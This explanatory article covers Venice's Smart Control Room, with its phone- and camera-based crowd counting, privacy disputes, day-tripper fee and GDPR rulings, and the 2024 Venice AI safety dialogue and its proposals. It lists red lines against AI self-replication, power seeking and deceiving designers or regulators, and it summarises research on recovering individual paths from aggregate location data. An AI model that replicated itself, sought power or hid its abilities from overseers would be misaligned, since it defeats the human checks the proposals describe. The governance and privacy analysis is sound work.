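# Venice: the 2024 AI safety dialogue and the Smart Control Room

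## How Venice built a system to count its visitors, 2017–2021

Venice's city government has run the Smart Control Room since 2020. This operations room and data platform counts people and boats from phone signals, cameras and transport records. The city's other connection to artificial intelligence is the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists, mainly from China and the West, met in September 2024. They called AI safety a global public good, meaning a benefit that no country can withhold from another and that one country's use does not diminish.

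Venice built the system because it did not know how many people were in the city. Before the pandemic, almost 30 million visitors a year came to a historic centre of about 50,000 residents, according to *Venice is watching tourists’ every move*, a CNN report republished by the American station KRDO. Hotels register their guests, but most visitors came for the day and were not registered anywhere. In *Unraveling pedestrian mobility on a road network using ICTs data*, Mizzi, Fabbri and colleagues (2018) noted that existing crowd figures were estimates from average transport data, and that Venice was still discussing how to count people properly.

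In July 2016 UNESCO's committee also urged the Italian authorities and the city to create integrated tools for monitoring tourist flows and traffic, especially in the lagoon. Comune di Venezia's *Piano Operativo Città di Venezia* (2023), the city's spending plan for a round of EU-backed projects, cites that recommendation and a practical problem. Buses, waterbuses, trams, car parks and police cameras each had their own control centre, and none of the operators could see what the others saw. High water, Carnival or a tram breakdown could bring the city close to paralysis within tens of minutes.

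### Procurement and cost

In December 2016 the city gave the job to Venis, the company it owns to run its information technology. Comune di Venezia's *Convenzione progettazione e realizzazione progetti nell'ambito del PON Metro* (2016), the agreement between the two, set aside €6.5 million for the control room, parking management and pedestrian-flow monitoring. The city would own whatever Venis bought or developed.

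Venis built the platform with outside firms. A tender in July 2017 opened an "innovation partnership", a procedure in which competing firms submit outline designs, those with the better designs develop them in detail, and the buyer then commissions one. If no design had satisfied the city, it could have stopped before commissioning one, having spent €300,000 plus VAT. Three groups of firms competed, and TIM (Telecom Italia, Italy's largest telecommunications company) won with its subsidiary Olivetti.

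TIM's slides (Fico and Jean, 2021, *Smart Control Room*) date the outline design to March 2018, and give November 2018 and April 2019 as the dates of the detailed design and the contract. April 2019 is probably the date of the contract, because the procedure required a finished design before a builder was chosen, and TIM dates its building work to 2019 and 2020.

The Smart Control Room opened early because of the pandemic. On 23 March 2020 the mayor set up a Covid-19 task force, which used the unfinished room as its base. By the end of June, 31 city employees were working there in shifts, according to the Comune di Venezia's end-of-term report, *Relazione di Fine Mandato 2015* (2020). The city and TIM presented the project to the press on 12 September 2020, although acceptance tests ran until December.

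The cost needs some untangling, because three different figures are in circulation. The city's plan breaks the project down as follows.

| Part of the project | Cost including VAT |
|---|---|
| Innovation partnership (competing designs, then construction) | €4,111,093 |
| Integration with existing systems, organisational work, premises | €1,260,650 |
| Launch, staff training, early maintenance | €400,845 |
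| Total | €5,772,588 |

The funding lines in the same plan total €5,672,134, about €100,000 less. All of it comes from PON Metro, Italy's programme for its 14 metropolitan cities, which draws on EU cohesion money. Corriere della Sera's *Venezia la bellezza diventa virtuale* (2020) reported that the city had also contributed its own money, but the plan shows no other public funding for the control room.

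CNN gave the cost as €3 million, but the better figure for the whole project is €5.7 million. The plan has no €3 million line. Before Italy's 22% VAT, the innovation partnership cost about €3.37 million, including €300,000 for the competing designs and about €3.07 million for construction. CNN's figure may be the construction amount, though this is an inference. If so, it excludes the premises, the integration work, the training and the tax.

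The third figure, €20 million, is for a larger scheme on Tronchetto, the island where the control room stands, beside the road and rail bridge. According to Il Gazzettino's *Polizia locale e mercati, via libera ai lavori*, the scheme includes a local police base, a carabinieri barracks, wholesale fish and produce markets and a coach park, and the city financed it through an agreement with a company called Vtre. The control room occupies part of the same building but had its own budget of nearly €500,000 of PON Metro money for the premises and €5 million for the technology. The technology was also meant to replace Argos, an older system for policing boat traffic that had led to a string of court defeats for the city.

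### From sensor to screen

The platform starts from data that the city's separate systems already produced, and adds new sensors where there were none.

Thirty-nine camera stations record the time and type of each passing boat. Another 60 stations combine a speed detector with a 360-degree camera. Only the local police use these, and they use them to issue fines. TIM installed high-definition cameras for boats and road traffic, with computers on site to do much of the image analysis (edge computing). The software distinguishes gondolas from waterbuses and delivery boats, and improves as it processes more examples.

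In Innovation Origins' *Venice regulates influx of visitors with smart information system* (2020), Paolo Bettio, the head of Venis, describes separate sensors that count pedestrians at 34 key points. The sensors produce a blurred black-and-white picture in which an operator sees only silhouettes. The silhouettes are enough to show how many people there are, how fast they are walking and roughly how tall they are, which separates children from adults. The platform combines this with public transport positions, parking availability, tide levels, weather forecasts and phone data from TIM.

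All of it goes into a "data lake", a common store for data in many formats. Software first converts the data to a standard form, so that a late waterbus and a crowded landing stage can appear on the same map for the same minute. It then looks for relations between the data series and condenses them into indices. *La piattaforma TIM per le Smart City* (Campagna, Jean and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works in TIM Urban Genius, the commercial product that grew out of the Venice project. Each index runs from 0 (critical) to 10 (optimal), and the indices are combined into one overall score, the "City Heartbeat", using weights that the administration chooses. The overall score therefore partly reflects policy, and a council that cares more about traffic than about tourism will get a different score from the same data.

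The city budgeted €199,889 for a companion project that distinguishes "nowcasting", estimating how many people are present now, from "forecasting", projecting crowds from stored data on past patterns and correcting the projection with live data. Bettio gave an example of forecasting: if the Rialto Bridge clogs around midnight on the third day of Carnival every year, staff can prepare for it. The design also included alerts for when pedestrian flows passed limits the city had set in advance.

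CNN's reporters saw the system on a Saturday in late 2020. One display mapped where visitors came from, using bars that shaded from white to red as numbers rose. Others tracked boats on the Grand Canal and logged how many minutes late each waterbus was running. Staff could also look back at earlier hours. By the time of the reporters' visit, 13,628 people had entered the city that day and 8,548 had left. At Piazzale Roma, where the road from the mainland ends, 1,688 people arrived in the hour after 7 a.m., presumably commuters. Arrivals there peaked at 2,411 at 10 a.m., when the day-trippers come.

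TIM advertised functions that the reporters did not see, including forecasts of how many people would be present, "sentiment analysis" (software that judges the mood of social media posts) and assisted navigation for people on foot. The city's end-of-term report confirms the boat monitoring, the pedestrian counters and the phone-based counts, all in use by June 2020. Forecasts were not ready then. Bettio said in May 2020 that they would come only once the system had built up enough past data. TIM (2025) describes predictive analysis as part of the room's work but gives no example of a forecast or of its accuracy. The only evidence for sentiment analysis and assisted navigation is TIM's own lists, as neither the end-of-term report nor CNN's account of its visit mentions them in operation.

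### How phones become head counts

The street sensors count people passing a point. They cannot show where people come from or how many are in a whole district, so the city relies on TIM's mobile network for both.

A switched-on phone exchanges signals with nearby antennas, and each signal identifies the cell, the small area that one antenna serves. TIM collects about 6.5 billion of these signals a day across its network. According to Campagna and colleagues, the system processes them anonymously and passes on statistics, not individual records. CNN's reporters still expected some people to have privacy concerns.

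The system sorts phones into groups using two rules. A phone from abroad counts as a visitor from the country that issued its SIM card. An Italian phone counts as a resident if it regularly appears in the city, and otherwise as coming from its home region. These rules are sensible, but they will misclassify some people. A German who has lived in Venice for years but kept a German number counts as a visitor. A mainland commuter who comes in five days a week could count as a resident, depending on how strictly TIM defines "regularly".

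The next step matters more. TIM sees only the phones on its own network, so it has to scale up:

estimated people = phones counted ÷ TIM's share of the people present

Campagna and colleagues put TIM's market share at about 30%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network detects 300 phones in a square. A 30% share would give an estimate of 1,000 people. But if only 20% of that crowd uses TIM, there are actually 1,500 people, and the estimate misses a third of them. TIM's share among foreigners is a separate problem because it depends on which Italian network their phones join.

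CNN reported that the platform logged 955 people around St Mark's Square over the course of that Saturday. Of these, 428 came from abroad and 527 were Italian, including 246 Venice residents. The other 281 Italians came from elsewhere, so 709 of the 955 people, or 74%, were visitors in the broad sense of not living in the city. This count may overstate tourism, because some of the 281 may well have been at work.

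A scaling error that affected every group equally would change the total of 955 but not the visitors' 74% share, while an error that affected only foreigners would change both. If the true number of foreigners had been 214, half the estimate, visitors would have made up 495 of 741 people, or 67%. They would still be the majority, but a city that wants to set policy on day-trippers would need to know which figure is right.

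### An early test of TIM's location data

Researchers had the same difficulty before the control room existed. Mizzi and colleagues obtained anonymised GPS positions from TIM for two crowded events in 2017: Carnival, and the Festa del Redentore in July, when Venetians cross a temporary floating bridge to the island of Giudecca and watch fireworks. These data differed from the cell counts that the control room uses. GPS is accurate to a few metres, enough to follow a walk through the streets, but positions were recorded only when someone was making a call or using the internet. Each device kept the same identification number for 24 hours.

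The team matched the positions to a street map, joined successive points by the most plausible route and threw out paths that implied impossible speeds. This left about 2,800 devices on the Carnival Sunday and 3,600 on the day of the Redentore, roughly 3% to 4% of the people thought to be in the city.

About 64% of the recorded movement in Venice took place on 13% of the street network by length during Carnival, and on 15% during the Redentore. Foreigners favoured Strada Nuova on the way to the Rialto and St Mark's, while Italians more often cut through the middle of the city. Because movement was so concentrated, a monitoring system could cover most of the traffic with a modest number of well-placed counters.

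The study also found that the average distance *s* people walked grew with the time *t* they had been out, roughly as *s* = *c·t*^α, where *c* is a constant. An exponent α of 1 would mean walking at a steady pace all day. It was 0.41 for Carnival and 0.58 for the Redentore, which means that people spent more and more of their time pausing as the day went on. The researchers estimated that a visitor who spends six hours in the historic centre walks for about two and a half of them.

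The most instructive part for the control room was a comparison of the GPS estimates with a manual count. Volunteers with counting devices stood on the Redentore bridge and tallied everyone who crossed. To match their tallies, the researchers had to assume that the sample contained only 1.6% of the people on the bridge, about half the rate for the city as a whole. Scaling up at the city-wide rate would therefore have counted only about half the crowd. When the bridge reopened after the fireworks, a net 14,000 people came back towards the centre, but the GPS estimate was about 8,000 too low. The researchers thought this was likely because people hurrying home had stopped using their phones.

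The control room's cell data should have less of that weakness, because TIM collects all network signalling, not just positions recorded during calls and browsing. Staff can also compare them with the street counters' figures. Still, the estimate failed when the crowd was densest, which is when a city most needs a reliable count.

### The platform since 2021

The biggest change since the control room opened is the length of its record. In May 2025 TIM still presented it as the "technological heart" of the city, and showed anonymised data from it at that year's Architecture Biennale. By then the platform had accumulated years of phone counts, which were used in 2026 to build a new picture of the city.

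*Venezia svuotata, il falso mito. Ogni giorno un milione la vive* (Brunetta, 2026) draws on three years of phone data that TIM gathered for the control room. On an average day 223,000 people are in the historic city. At night about 48,000 residents and 35,000 overnight visitors remain. The busiest day of the three years was the Saturday of the Redentore, with 305,000 people, and the quietest was Christmas Day, with 131,000. The Venice Sustainability Foundation, which Renato Brunetta heads, carried out the analysis. He uses the figures to argue that Venice has a large daytime population of workers, students and visitors who are missing from the residents' register, and that the city is therefore not emptying.

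The foundation is an interested party because TIM is one of its co-founding members, as FIRSTonline's *Tim diventa socio co-fondatore della Fondazione Venezia capitale mondiale della sostenibilità* reported. Any error in the scaling step also affects the totals. The ratio between days is more reliable, because a constant error in TIM's share would cancel out. By that measure, about 2.3 times as many people entered the historic city on the busiest day as on the quietest.

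## From counting visitors to charging them: the surveillance debate, 2021–2026

By 2021 the Smart Control Room could estimate how many people were in Venice and where they came from, and the city's leaders wanted to use those estimates to control crowds. In a New York Times report of October 2021, *Venice, overwhelmed by tourists, tries tracking them*, Bubola described a plan to have gates at the main entry points from the following summer. Day visitors would have to book and pay up to €10, with the highest price on days when officials expected crowds. If too many people wanted to come, the city would turn some away.

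### The arguments over monitoring

Mayor Luigi Brugnaro and his allies said they wanted a more liveable city for Venetians and could not manage day-trippers without knowing how many there were. Officials would use phone counts to see when a bridge was about to clog, and the booking system would suggest other routes or dates. Paolo Bettio, the head of Venis, told Bubola that the alternative to pragmatism was to live "in the world of fairy tales".

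Officials responded to privacy concerns by saying that TIM supplies aggregated data, meaning totals for groups of people, so the city cannot follow anyone. Marco Bettini, a manager at Venis, repeated this to the Italian news site Il Post in June 2022, calling the data anonymous and saying his staff wanted to study patterns, not do anything illegal. Biscuolo's *Venezia addio, cantava, mentre una lacrima scendeva* (2022), a hostile post on a mailing list about technology and society, reproduces much of the Il Post article.

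Critics raised several objections. Luca Corsato, a data manager in Venice, told Bubola that phone users probably had no idea a city could buy their data. He knew of cities that had bought location data for particular events, but of none that made such "massive and constant" use of it to monitor tourists. The city had also put up hundreds of cameras to catch criminals and reckless boaters, and later began using them to track visitors as well. The phone data cover Venetians too, although officials said they were interested in tourists, whom they could usually recognise by their shorter stays.

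The journalist Alberto Puliafito investigated the subject in a video series, *Smart Controlled*. According to the synopsis in Alemagna's post to the same mailing list, *Venezia, contributo di accesso e Smart Control Room*, Puliafito asks in the first episode whether smart cities endanger freedom and privacy. He also questions spending EU cohesion money on a control room, because the money is meant to reduce inequality between places and he doubts that a control room does that.

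Other Venetians objected to what the plan would turn the city into. Giorgio Santuzzo, a photographer and artist, said it amounted to declaring Venice a museum. Shopkeepers' associations complained of a "cage". *Venezia città aperta* (2026), an issue of the Venetian cultural journal Engramma, later developed the argument, holding that a city is a public good, so access to it cannot depend on payment. It argues that a place with a perimeter and an entrance ticket is a theme park, whatever the council calls the charge.

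Some residents accepted the monitoring if it would reduce the number of tourists. Cristiano Padovese, a waiter, disliked the idea of constant surveillance but said, "if it can help skim from the tourism, then why not."

The city's answer about anonymity addresses only part of the criticism. Corsato's point about consent would still apply if nobody could be identified, and Santuzzo's would still apply if the city collected no data.

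### How anonymous are the phone data?

Whether the city can follow individual phones depends on the data TIM gives it. An individual trace lists the places and times at which one phone appeared, with a code in place of the owner's name. An area count gives only the number of phones in one place during one interval. The city says it receives area counts.

Individual location traces are very hard to anonymise. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with locations accurate to the nearest antenna and times to the hour. For 95% of people, four points picked at random from their trace were enough to distinguish it from everyone else's. Blurring the data helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness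 by about a fifth. Someone who knew four places where a neighbour had been, and when, could probably find the neighbour's trace and read the rest of it.

Area counts are safer, but they can also reveal individual movements, as Fengli Xu and colleagues showed in *Trajectory Recovery from Ash* (2017). They tried to reconstruct people's paths using only the number of users at each location in each time interval. For the night, they assumed that people mostly stayed where they were. For the day, they predicted each person's next position from the previous movement, then matched people to locations in the way that best fitted all the predictions. To link one day's path to the next, they looked for repeated habits. On two real datasets, one from a mobile network and one from an app, they recovered paths with about 73% to 91% accuracy.

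A recovered path has no name attached. But since most paths are unique, a little outside knowledge could supply one.

The attack would probably work badly on Venice's day-trippers, because it needs the same people to keep reappearing and they leave after a few hours. It also needs exact counts, and the Venice figures are estimates scaled up from TIM's own customers. Residents and commuters reappear every day, so they may be more exposed than the tourists the city says it is interested in.

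How much the data reveal about individuals depends on the size of the cells, the length of the time step, and the minimum count below which TIM withholds a figure. A total of 3,000 people in a district over a whole day reveals almost nothing about any of them, but a total of two people in one street over five minutes might reveal a lot. Bettini mentioned none of these settings when he defended the data as anonymous. Simone Venturini, then the city's tourism councillor, told Bubola that staff knew "minute by minute" how many people were passing, which suggests that at least some of the data have a short time step.

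The way TIM divides people into groups also matters, because the groups can quickly become small. Bubola reported that the system was designed to collect people's age, sex, country of origin and prior location. This does not contradict the official claim, because TIM could supply a total for each group. CNN's reporters saw a count of 955 people around St Mark's Square in 2020. Dividing them by two sexes, six age bands and 20 places of origin (the last two numbers are invented) would produce 240 groups averaging about four people each. For Italians the real list of origins is much longer, since Bettini said the control room could see which census area they came from.

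Biscuolo asked sarcastically how anyone could work out the home area of an anonymous phone. TIM probably does this before it aggregates the data, when it sorts phones into residents and visitors. City staff may well never see an individual record, as they maintain, but TIM must process individual records to produce the totals. The data the city receives is plausibly anonymous, but outsiders cannot check this without the three settings.

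### From gates to QR codes

The first gates arrived at the control room for test runs in 2021. Italy's culture minister, Dario Franceschini, called them "invasive". The city later began charging day visitors without using the gates.

Parliament authorised the access fee in the budget law for 2019, and the council adopted its first rules that year. *Il Contributo d'Accesso come misura di visitor management* (Bombonati, Moretti and Tamma, 2025) describes technical amendments and then a postponement because of the pandemic. The original law applied the fee only to visitors who arrived with a transport company. Parliament removed that condition in 2022, and the council passed new rules in September 2023 on a joint proposal from the councillors for taxation and tourism (Comune di Venezia, *Regolamento per l'istituzione e la disciplina del contributo di accesso*, 2023).

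Under those rules, visitors pay online or at a ticket office and receive a QR code. Stewards check the codes at the station, Piazzale Roma and other busy points. Overnight guests are exempt because they already pay a tourist tax through their hotel. The city has never limited the number of bookings, so nobody is turned away.

In the table, the results for the first two seasons are the city's own, from Comune di Venezia's *Regolamento per l'istituzione e la disciplina del contributo di accesso* (2024) and its 2025 successor. The information on the third season comes from press reports.

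| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 29 | 54 | 60 |
| Price | €5 | €5 if paid at least four days ahead, otherwise €10 | As in 2025 |
| Payments | 485,062 | 723,497 | About 683,000 |
| Revenue | €2.2–2.4 million | €5.4 million | €5.2 million |
| Payments per day | 16,726 | 13,398 | About 11,400 |

The city first gave its 2024 revenue as €2,425,310, which is exactly €5 per payment, and a year later put it at €2,249,505. For 2026, InTrieste's *Venice Day-Tripper Fee Raises More Than €5 Million* (2026) gives only "more than 650,000" paid vouchers. The figure of 683,000 follows from Zazoom's *Ticket d'accesso a Venezia incassi giù del 15 per cento* (2026), an extract from Corriere del Veneto, which reports about 40,000 fewer people than in 2025. Its headline is misleading, because revenue fell by about 4% while payments per day fell by 15%.

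Daily payments in 2026 were therefore almost a third lower than in 2024. Zazoom's *Ticket a Venezia oltre 2600 multe* (2026), another extract from the same newspaper, reports a 32.3% fall.

This does not show that visitor numbers fell by a third, because the 2024 season consisted mostly of weekends and spring holidays, while the later seasons added Fridays and more of July, which are quieter. Between 2024 and 2025, average payments fell by 20% across all days, but by 16% on Saturdays and 17% on Sundays. Tourism was also weaker in general, with overnight stays in the historic centre 4.6% lower in January to May 2025 than a year earlier. In 2026 it rained through much of April and May, and July was extremely hot.

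Il Post's *Venezia comincia a fare sul serio* (2026) describes a boycott in 2025 in which residents, who may invite as many guests as they like, gave tourists their invitation codes so that they could visit without paying. The boycott probably explains little of the fall in payments, which dropped by more than 3,000 a day that year, while registrations by residents' guests rose by about 400 a day. However, the city warns that its exemption figures for 2024 and 2025 are not strictly comparable.

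Opinions on the fee's effect have differed since the first season. City officials pointed out that the number of day-trippers stayed below the peak of 30 April 2023 on all 29 fee days in 2024. This is weak evidence, because a single exceptional day is a poor baseline. Wacogne and Salerno (2024), in *Conto alla rovescia*, concluded from the same season that the fee had not reduced the pressure of tourism. After the 2026 season, officials told the press that crowding had eased on the busiest days, but called the finding preliminary. The fee may have discouraged some day-trippers, particularly once late bookers had to pay €10, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published figures.

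The control room's data have played a smaller part in the entry fee than planned in 2021. Phone counts were supposed to guide the booking system and the price, but the price depends on how early people pay, and the calendar follows weekends and holidays. The city did use phone counts from 2023 and 2024 to support its finding that Sundays are quieter, and it listed phone data among the sources for its wider evaluation in 2024 and 2025. Neither set of results compares the total number of people in the city on days with and without the fee. The room also has a practical role on fee days. Engramma quotes a May 2026 report by the local news site VeneziaToday that more than 150 stewards, checkers and police officers worked "under the eye" of the Smart Control Room.

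### The ruling on the fee's registration system

When the city announced its booking system, the newsletter Privacy Chronicles warned that officials could combine named bookings with the control room's tracking and turn Venice into an open-air cage. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, and area counts contain nothing that would link them to a name. However, the booking system alone caused problems for the city.

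On 4 August 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the city €10,000 for breaching the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The problem was mainly how the city treated people who did not have to pay. Finestre sull'Arte's *Venice, the Guarantor* lists some of those who had to register in advance to prove they were exempt: workers, students, people with disabilities, patients with medical appointments, and people visiting relatives living or imprisoned in the city. In 2024 the system recorded 3.6 million daily bookings, 87% of them for people who owed nothing.

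The Garante found that this breached most of the GDPR's basic principles:

- **Data minimisation.** An organisation may collect only what it needs. The city asked exempt people why they were travelling, though they could have shown a document or signed a declaration if a steward stopped them. The Garante expected the city to use only a negligible share of the data for tax purposes.
- **Purpose limitation.** The city's rules also linked registration to monitoring tourist flows and planning services. The Garante was unconvinced, since the city had never set a daily limit on visitors that might have justified collecting so much.
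- **Storage limitation.** People could register months before their visit, and the city kept their data for all that time.
- **Integrity and confidentiality.** Italy's financial police found that users of the public registration kiosks could change the browser settings, which might have exposed what earlier users had entered.

It also found breaches of lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and of the duty to build privacy into a system from the start. The fine of up to €20 million mentioned in some press coverage is only the maximum the GDPR allows.

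The Garante ordered the city to exempt more groups from registration, to stop collecting the data of residents' guests, and to specify how later checks would work. On 11 September 2025 twelve councillors submitted a written question to Venturini, reproduced in Comune di Venezia's *Chiarimenti sulle azioni che l'Amministrazione intende intraprendere* (2025). They asked what the city would change and by when, whether it had begun a security audit, and why it had ignored earlier warnings from councillors and residents.

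The best-documented changes came before the ruling. In 2025 the city stopped requiring students and residents of the Veneto region to register, and reported that this caused no serious problems. During the proceedings it also widened a general category of "other exemptions", so that people had to give fewer details, and simplified the procedure for residents, disabled people and hotel guests. The Garante considered these steps insufficient. The city's actions after the ruling are harder to establish, but it still exempted friends of residents in 2026.

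*Comune di Venezia*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, describes the case as solely about exemptions from the fee. The Garante does not appear to have ruled on the Smart Control Room.

### When a camera that only counts is processing personal data

Two decisions about other cities suggest how the Garante might view the control room's cameras. In January 2024 it fined the city of Trento €50,000 over EU-funded research projects that analysed footage from street cameras, sound from street microphones and messages from social media. Trento had argued that it anonymised the material, but the Garante found that its methods were inadequate and that the city had no proper legal basis for the work.

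The Milan case is closer to Venice's because it was only about counting traffic. AMAT, a transport agency owned by the city, had installed two cameras with software that counted pedestrians, bicycles, scooters and vehicles. Once the system was running, the software examined each frame for a twentieth of a second and kept only the totals. AMAT argued that it was not processing personal data, since the software immediately turned each image into a number.

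Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) rejected this. The system has to capture a clear image of each person to count them, and it makes no difference how briefly it does so or that no human sees the image. AMAT had also stored some footage with blurred faces and number plates to test the software. The Garante held that this was still personal data, because build, clothing, position or the camera's location could identify someone. It had reasoned the same way about Trento.

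By the Garante's reasoning, blurring footage does not exempt it from the GDPR. This weakens Venetian officials' defence of their pedestrian sensors, which is that operators see only blurred silhouettes. It would not make the sensors illegal. The Garante dropped its objection to AMAT's legal basis, and instead found that the agency had informed the public badly and could not prove that it had assessed the privacy risks before it started. Venice would have to meet the same requirements. The reasoning applies to cameras and does not settle whether TIM's totals are anonymous.

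### Venturini as mayor

"We have total control of the city," Venturini told Bubola in 2021, looking at the control room's screens. He was elected mayor on 25 May 2026 and within a month proposed raising the fee to as much as €50 on the busiest days.

Opposition councillors replied on 26 June in *Contributo d'accesso* (Albanese, Martella and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the fee had neither managed the flow of tourists nor improved residents' lives, and that an increase would need a new national law. They objected to making wealth the only test of who may enter, and asked the mayor whether the city had worked out how many people Venice can hold, and whether and when it would publish the Smart Control Room's data.

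The season closed a month later. City officials are considering whether to keep, change or extend the fee in 2027, and the budget councillor, Michele Zuin, says the aims are still fairness between overnight and day visitors and money for measures such as lower waste charges. Corriere del Veneto's first assessment of the 2026 results noted that the missing figures included the total number of people in the city on days when the fee applied, which the control room was built to produce.

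## The September 2024 meeting of Western and Chinese scientists and its statement

The AI safety meeting was probably held in Venice more because of one of its hosts than because of the city. Artdaily's *Berggruen Arts & Culture to open Venice's first major art space* (2024) reported that Nicolas Berggruen, a billionaire philanthropist, acquired the Casa dei Tre Oci, a neo-Gothic house in Venice, in 2021. The house became the European headquarters of the Berggruen Institute, the think tank he co-founded, and opened in March 2024 with a residency for Chinese intellectuals. In its account of the opening, the Berggruen Institute (2024) called the centre a "bridge between East and West".

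The other host was the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it as a project of FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, and it became independent in the second half of 2024. It takes no money from AI companies.

Venice's city government had no visible part in the meeting. The organisers do not mention it in their accounts, and no city official signed the statement. The meeting had no connection with the Smart Control Room either.

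Most accounts date the meeting to 5–8 September 2024. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6–8 September, but FAR.AI's list of events, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, gives the 5th as the start. The programme lasted three days, so the 5th may have been an arrival day.

### Who took part

Four computer scientists convened the meeting: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Meaghan Tobin reported in the New York Times that Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part remotely. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also joined remotely, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓*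 (2024), an article from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang heads.

The scientists spent the first day discussing early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and turned these discussions into a statement. On the second day they presented it to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Robinson and Cuéllar then signed it too.

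The dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signatories of the Venice statement. Twelve were based at Chinese institutions, some of which were state-funded. Two signatories worked for AI developers: Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings, compares them to "track II" diplomacy, in which participants do not officially represent their governments. The Venice meeting broadly fits that description, although one signatory was a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator. The participants could not commit the United States or China to anything, but they could work out what a future agreement might contain.

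### The earlier meetings and the five red lines

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), an article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, wrongly gives the location as Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI safety summit soon afterwards. The Ditchley participants called AI safety a global public good eleven months before that phrase became the title of the Venice statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text of their statement. They wanted governments to define red lines and to shut down every copy of any system that crossed one, but did not list the lines.

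The second meeting did. It took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as co-host, and 24 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to duplicate itself or make itself more capable unless people expressly approve and take part. This includes building new systems as capable as itself.
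- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
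- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Four of the lines concern what a system can do, which developers can at least try to test in advance. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, so a developer would have to predict its behaviour. The deception line protects the tests, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass every other check. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave room for argument about where each line falls.

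*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), another FAR.AI press release, reports that the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials on the second day in Beijing, and that the officials were enthusiastic about it. Representatives of Zhipu AI and ByteDance had also signed the statement, but the newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out that it didn't bind either company to any safety measure. The participants in Venice therefore turned to enforcement.

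### An international body for national authorities

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and one of the signatories, raised the possibility that someone might detect a model starting to improve itself. "Who are you going to call?" she asked Tobin. At the time, there was no plan for how to respond.

The first proposal in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) was meant to fill that gap. Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every member state adopted a minimum set of measures:

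- **Registration**, so that a government knows which advanced models exist in its country.
- **Disclosure** of information about those models.
- **Tripwires.** The signatories did not define the term, but it usually means conditions, agreed in advance, that trigger a response.

The authorities would also report incidents and prepare a joint contingency plan for severe ones. Tobin reported that the group wanted governments to be able to warn each other of risks without companies having to reveal trade secrets to competitors.

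Over time, the international body could also set standards for checking that countries were applying the rules at home. States would enforce these standards on one another through rewards and penalties, for example by making access to their markets depend on compliance. A developer in a country with weak rules would then lose foreign customers, which would give its government a reason to tighten the rules. The signatories regarded this body as only a first step toward an international regime that could prevent anyone from developing models that pose a global catastrophic risk.

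### Safety cases above a threshold

The second proposal, the safety assurance framework, would require developers to prove to their national authority that their systems will not cross a red line. Because regulators could not wait until a model had crossed a red line, the framework adds an early-warning threshold, a lower level of capability at which the model may be getting close.

| | Below the early-warning threshold | Above it |
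|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Limited testing and evaluation | A high-confidence safety case |
| Outside approval | None specified | States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment |

States would also require developers to test regularly for dangerous capabilities and allow independent audits before deployment. Auditors would need enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. The statement uses firmer wording for tests and audits, which states "should" require, than for expert approval, which they "could" require. A country could therefore adopt most of the framework and still let a company release a model that independent experts had not approved.

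The signatories wanted safety cases because testing gives only a rough picture of a model. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt or better tools might bring the ability out. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the system is safe, as engineers do in other fields where failures can kill people. For very advanced systems, the case should also cover the company, including whether its staff have incentives to report problems.

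In one simple kind of safety case, the developer argues that a model is not capable of the harm in question. Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template of this kind for cyberattacks in late 2024, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes. The argument is harder to make once a model passes an early-warning threshold, because the model is by definition close to having the capability. The developer would have to rely more on safeguards, such as filters and restrictions on who may use the model.

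The obligations would continue after release. The signatories suggested automated checks of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems depend on AI. Software could also check whether the assumptions in the safety case still held, and safely shut the model down if someone ran it in an environment it was not designed for. One reason for these measures is that AI systems may increasingly interact with each other, which could create risks that tests of a single model would miss.

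### Funds for independent research

The third proposal was a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check claims about AI without exposing confidential information. At first, governments would use these methods to confirm a developer's test results and check that its promised safeguards were in place. Later, they might use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned outside audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

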